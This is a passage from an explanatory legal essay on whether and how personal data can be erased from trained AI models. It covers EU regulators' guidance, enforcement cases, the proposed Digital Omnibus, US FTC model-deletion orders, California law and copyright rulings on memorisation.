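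The hardest case is sensitive data such as health information, which the GDPR forbids companies to process unless an exception applies. A scraper cannot avoid collecting some of this data. The EDPB suggests drawing on *GC and Others*, in which the EU Court of Justice held that this ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A company could rely on similar reasoning for sensitive data it collects incidentally, provided it takes steps to prevent both collection and disclosure. According to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the steps in the draft guidelines range from filtering before collection to monitoring outputs after deployment, and include model unlearning.

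Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects to comparing trained models with search engines. It argues that the court could be lenient with search engines because they can remove a result for one person, on request and verifiably, whereas nobody can do the same for personal data in a trained model. It reads the EDPB as accepting that personal data cannot really be deleted from a model at present. The commentary adds that output filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stays in the weights.

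The first objection is convincing, although retraining, which is expensive, does remove data. The second is too strong for a service that keeps its weights private. If a filter stops strangers from learning about the user's illness, it prevents much of the harm she fears.

### When the French regulator expects retraining

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives practical advice on individual erasure requests in its 2025 recommendations. It takes the view that a model trained on personal data will often fall under the GDPR, because the model may have memorised some of that data. When someone asks for erasure, the provider should try to find out what the model has memorised about them. The person can help by supplying the prompt that produced the data, and the provider can run its own test prompts.

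If the provider still has the training data and retraining would not be disproportionate, it should remove the person's data and retrain. It can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. If it no longer has the data or retraining would be disproportionate, it can use filters, provided it can show that they are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers filters that apply general rules against disclosing personal data over filters that use a blacklist of people who have complained. General rules partly answer the earlier objection that a filter forces the provider to keep sensitive data. Providers should also give corrected versions of the model to companies that use it, and can require those companies by contract to switch.

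Proportionality depends on the cost of retraining, the sensitivity of the data and the risk that the model will disclose it. The same sentence about the user's illness could therefore get different treatment depending on where the provider used it. Repeating the fine-tuning costs about $5,800, and the provider can handle several requests in one run, so it would struggle to argue that this is disproportionate for health data. If the sentence came from her blog and went into a base model that costs millions to train, a filter would probably be enough until the provider trains its next model.

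### Cases against AI companies in Europe

Regulators have so far tested these ideas mostly indirectly. Italy's authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023 and set conditions for its return. One condition let people, including non-users, ask OpenAI to correct false data about them, or to erase it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI told the Garante that correction was not possible at the time and offered erasure instead, and the service resumed in April.

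In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a public information campaign, but not to delete a model. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, has raised the issue by challenging false statements that chatbots make about people. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could not block it without also blocking other information about him.

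In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted murderer of his own children. ChatGPT had by then started searching the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. The complaint is not known to have produced a ruling on the weights. Unlearning does not address this problem, because the murder story was not in the training data, and removing Holmen's records would not necessarily stop a model from inventing it.

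Other challengers have tried to intervene before training. In August 2024 the DPC took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. The DPC dropped the case after X agreed to stop using posts from a period of about three months. It opened an inquiry into Grok in 2025, having already started one into Google's PaLM 2. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*, the PaLM 2 inquiry examines whether Google met any duty to assess the risks to people's data beforehand. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and lost. None of these disputes ended with an order to destroy a language model.

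The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to act early. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews five years of voluntary talks with companies, mostly about products they had not yet launched. The report's observations on AI include chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, gives an example of this approach. Several companies had planned to train on material that their AI agents drew from users' private messages, but committed not to after the DPC told them that this would breach the GDPR. The intrusion also affects people who write to an agent's user and probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. Prevention is more useful to them than erasure, since they would not know that there was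 anything to erase.

The commitments cover private communications such as email and direct messages, but they do not stop a chat service from training on conversations with its assistant. The Data Protection Commission reminds people to use the opt-outs. It also warns that companies may use sensitive data for training only in full compliance with the GDPR. That warning covers the user's description of her illness, which is health data whether or not she meant to submit it for training.

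### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One new article, 88c, would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, called the article unnecessary in a joint opinion of February 2026 because Opinion 28/2024 already allows this.

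The parts that matter more for weights are less prominent. According to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*, a recital (part of the explanatory text that opens an EU law) acknowledges that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model. That sentence would make Hamburg's position hard to maintain.

Under a second provision, a company that finds sensitive data was included in training by accident must remove it. The Commission's text, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, makes an exception for disproportionate effort, notably where removing memorised data "would require re-engineering the AI system or AI model". The company must then prevent the data from being used to infer outputs and from reaching third parties. For the first time, EU legislation would allow suppression in place of removal. A company that publishes its weights would struggle to meet even this requirement,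 because everyone who downloads the weights also receives the memorised data.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the idea of legitimate interest, renumbered the article as 88bis, and refused to narrow the definition of personal data. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises their text on sensitive data as requiring deletion unless it is technically impossible. If the wording bears that out, it is stricter than the Commission's test, because retraining is expensive but nearly always possible.

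Critics and supporters disagree about how much the new article changes. Cornelißen expects that companies will still have to balance their interests against people's, because legitimate interest always requires it, and notes that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb reads the article as a presumption in the companies' favour and says that the safeguards would apply even if it did not mention them.

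The chat user can currently argue that the provider trained on her chats unlawfully, which is one ground for erasure under Article 17. A clear statement that such training can be lawful would weaken that argument. Objecting would still give her another route to erasure, but only if the weights contain her personal data.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a site that campaigns on the subject. The institutions can start negotiating only after the Parliament has agreed its position.

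### Orders to delete models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019:

| Company and year | Data at issue | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected by deception | Algorithms and equations derived from the profiles |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos, some from people who had closed their accounts | Face recognition models developed with users' photos |
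| WW International, 2022 | Children's data from a weight-loss app | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Ring, 2023 | Home videos that staff and contractors had viewed unlawfully | Models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face images from shops | Models and algorithms derived from the images |

The Everalbum case is the closest to the chat user's situation. The company promised to delete people's photos when they closed their accounts, but kept them. The FTC ordered it to delete both the photos and the models trained on them.

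The FTC based these orders on where the model came from and required the company to give up whatever it had derived from data it should not have had, so it never had to settle whether a photo was "in" the model. This is closer to a demand that the data have no influence at all than anything in European law. The remedy is meant to stop companies profiting from misconduct. Individuals cannot apply to the FTC to have a model deleted, and an order follows only if the company broke the law. Most of the orders were settlements, so courts have hardly tested the remedy, and all of them concerned models much smaller and cheaper than a large language model. Ordering a company to destroy a large language model over the data of a few users would be a far harder decision.

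California gives individuals a right to deletion. Since January 2025, under Assembly Bill 1008, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". In effect, the legal test is whether the information can be extracted, so a chat model that can produce a user's phone number contains personal information, but one that learned only general patterns from her chats does not.

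The right is narrower than the definition because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which includes her chats but not what her sister wrote about her. The law also excludes much publicly available information, so her blog may fall outside the right. It doesn't specify how a business should delete information from an AI system, or whether adding a filter would mean that the system is no longer "capable" of output.

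### Copyright courts on what weights contain

Copyright cases raise a similar question without the complication of identity, since the issue is only whether a song is in the weights. Two courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025 and seemed to disagree.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not store or reproduce them and never did. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics in passages too long and too close to the originals to be coincidence. The court treated memorisation in the weights as a reproduction under copyright law, even though no single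 weight holds a line of text.

The facts account for much of the difference. GEMA proved that particular songs could be extracted from the model. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the UK, leaving the question of whether the model as a whole was a copy under UK law. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and Getty received permission to appeal on that question.

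The German reasoning is more useful for data protection because it treats memorisation as something to prove for each work. That fits the EDPB's approach and also shows how heavy the burden is for an ordinary person. GEMA could compare the model's answers with published lyrics, but the chat user would have to prompt the model with parts of a conversation that she may no longer have, because she asked the provider to delete it.

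In the United States, *Bartz v Anthropic* settled without a ruling on what the weights contain. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and the settlement received preliminary approval in September 2025. It requires the company to destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, but not to destroy or retrain any model.
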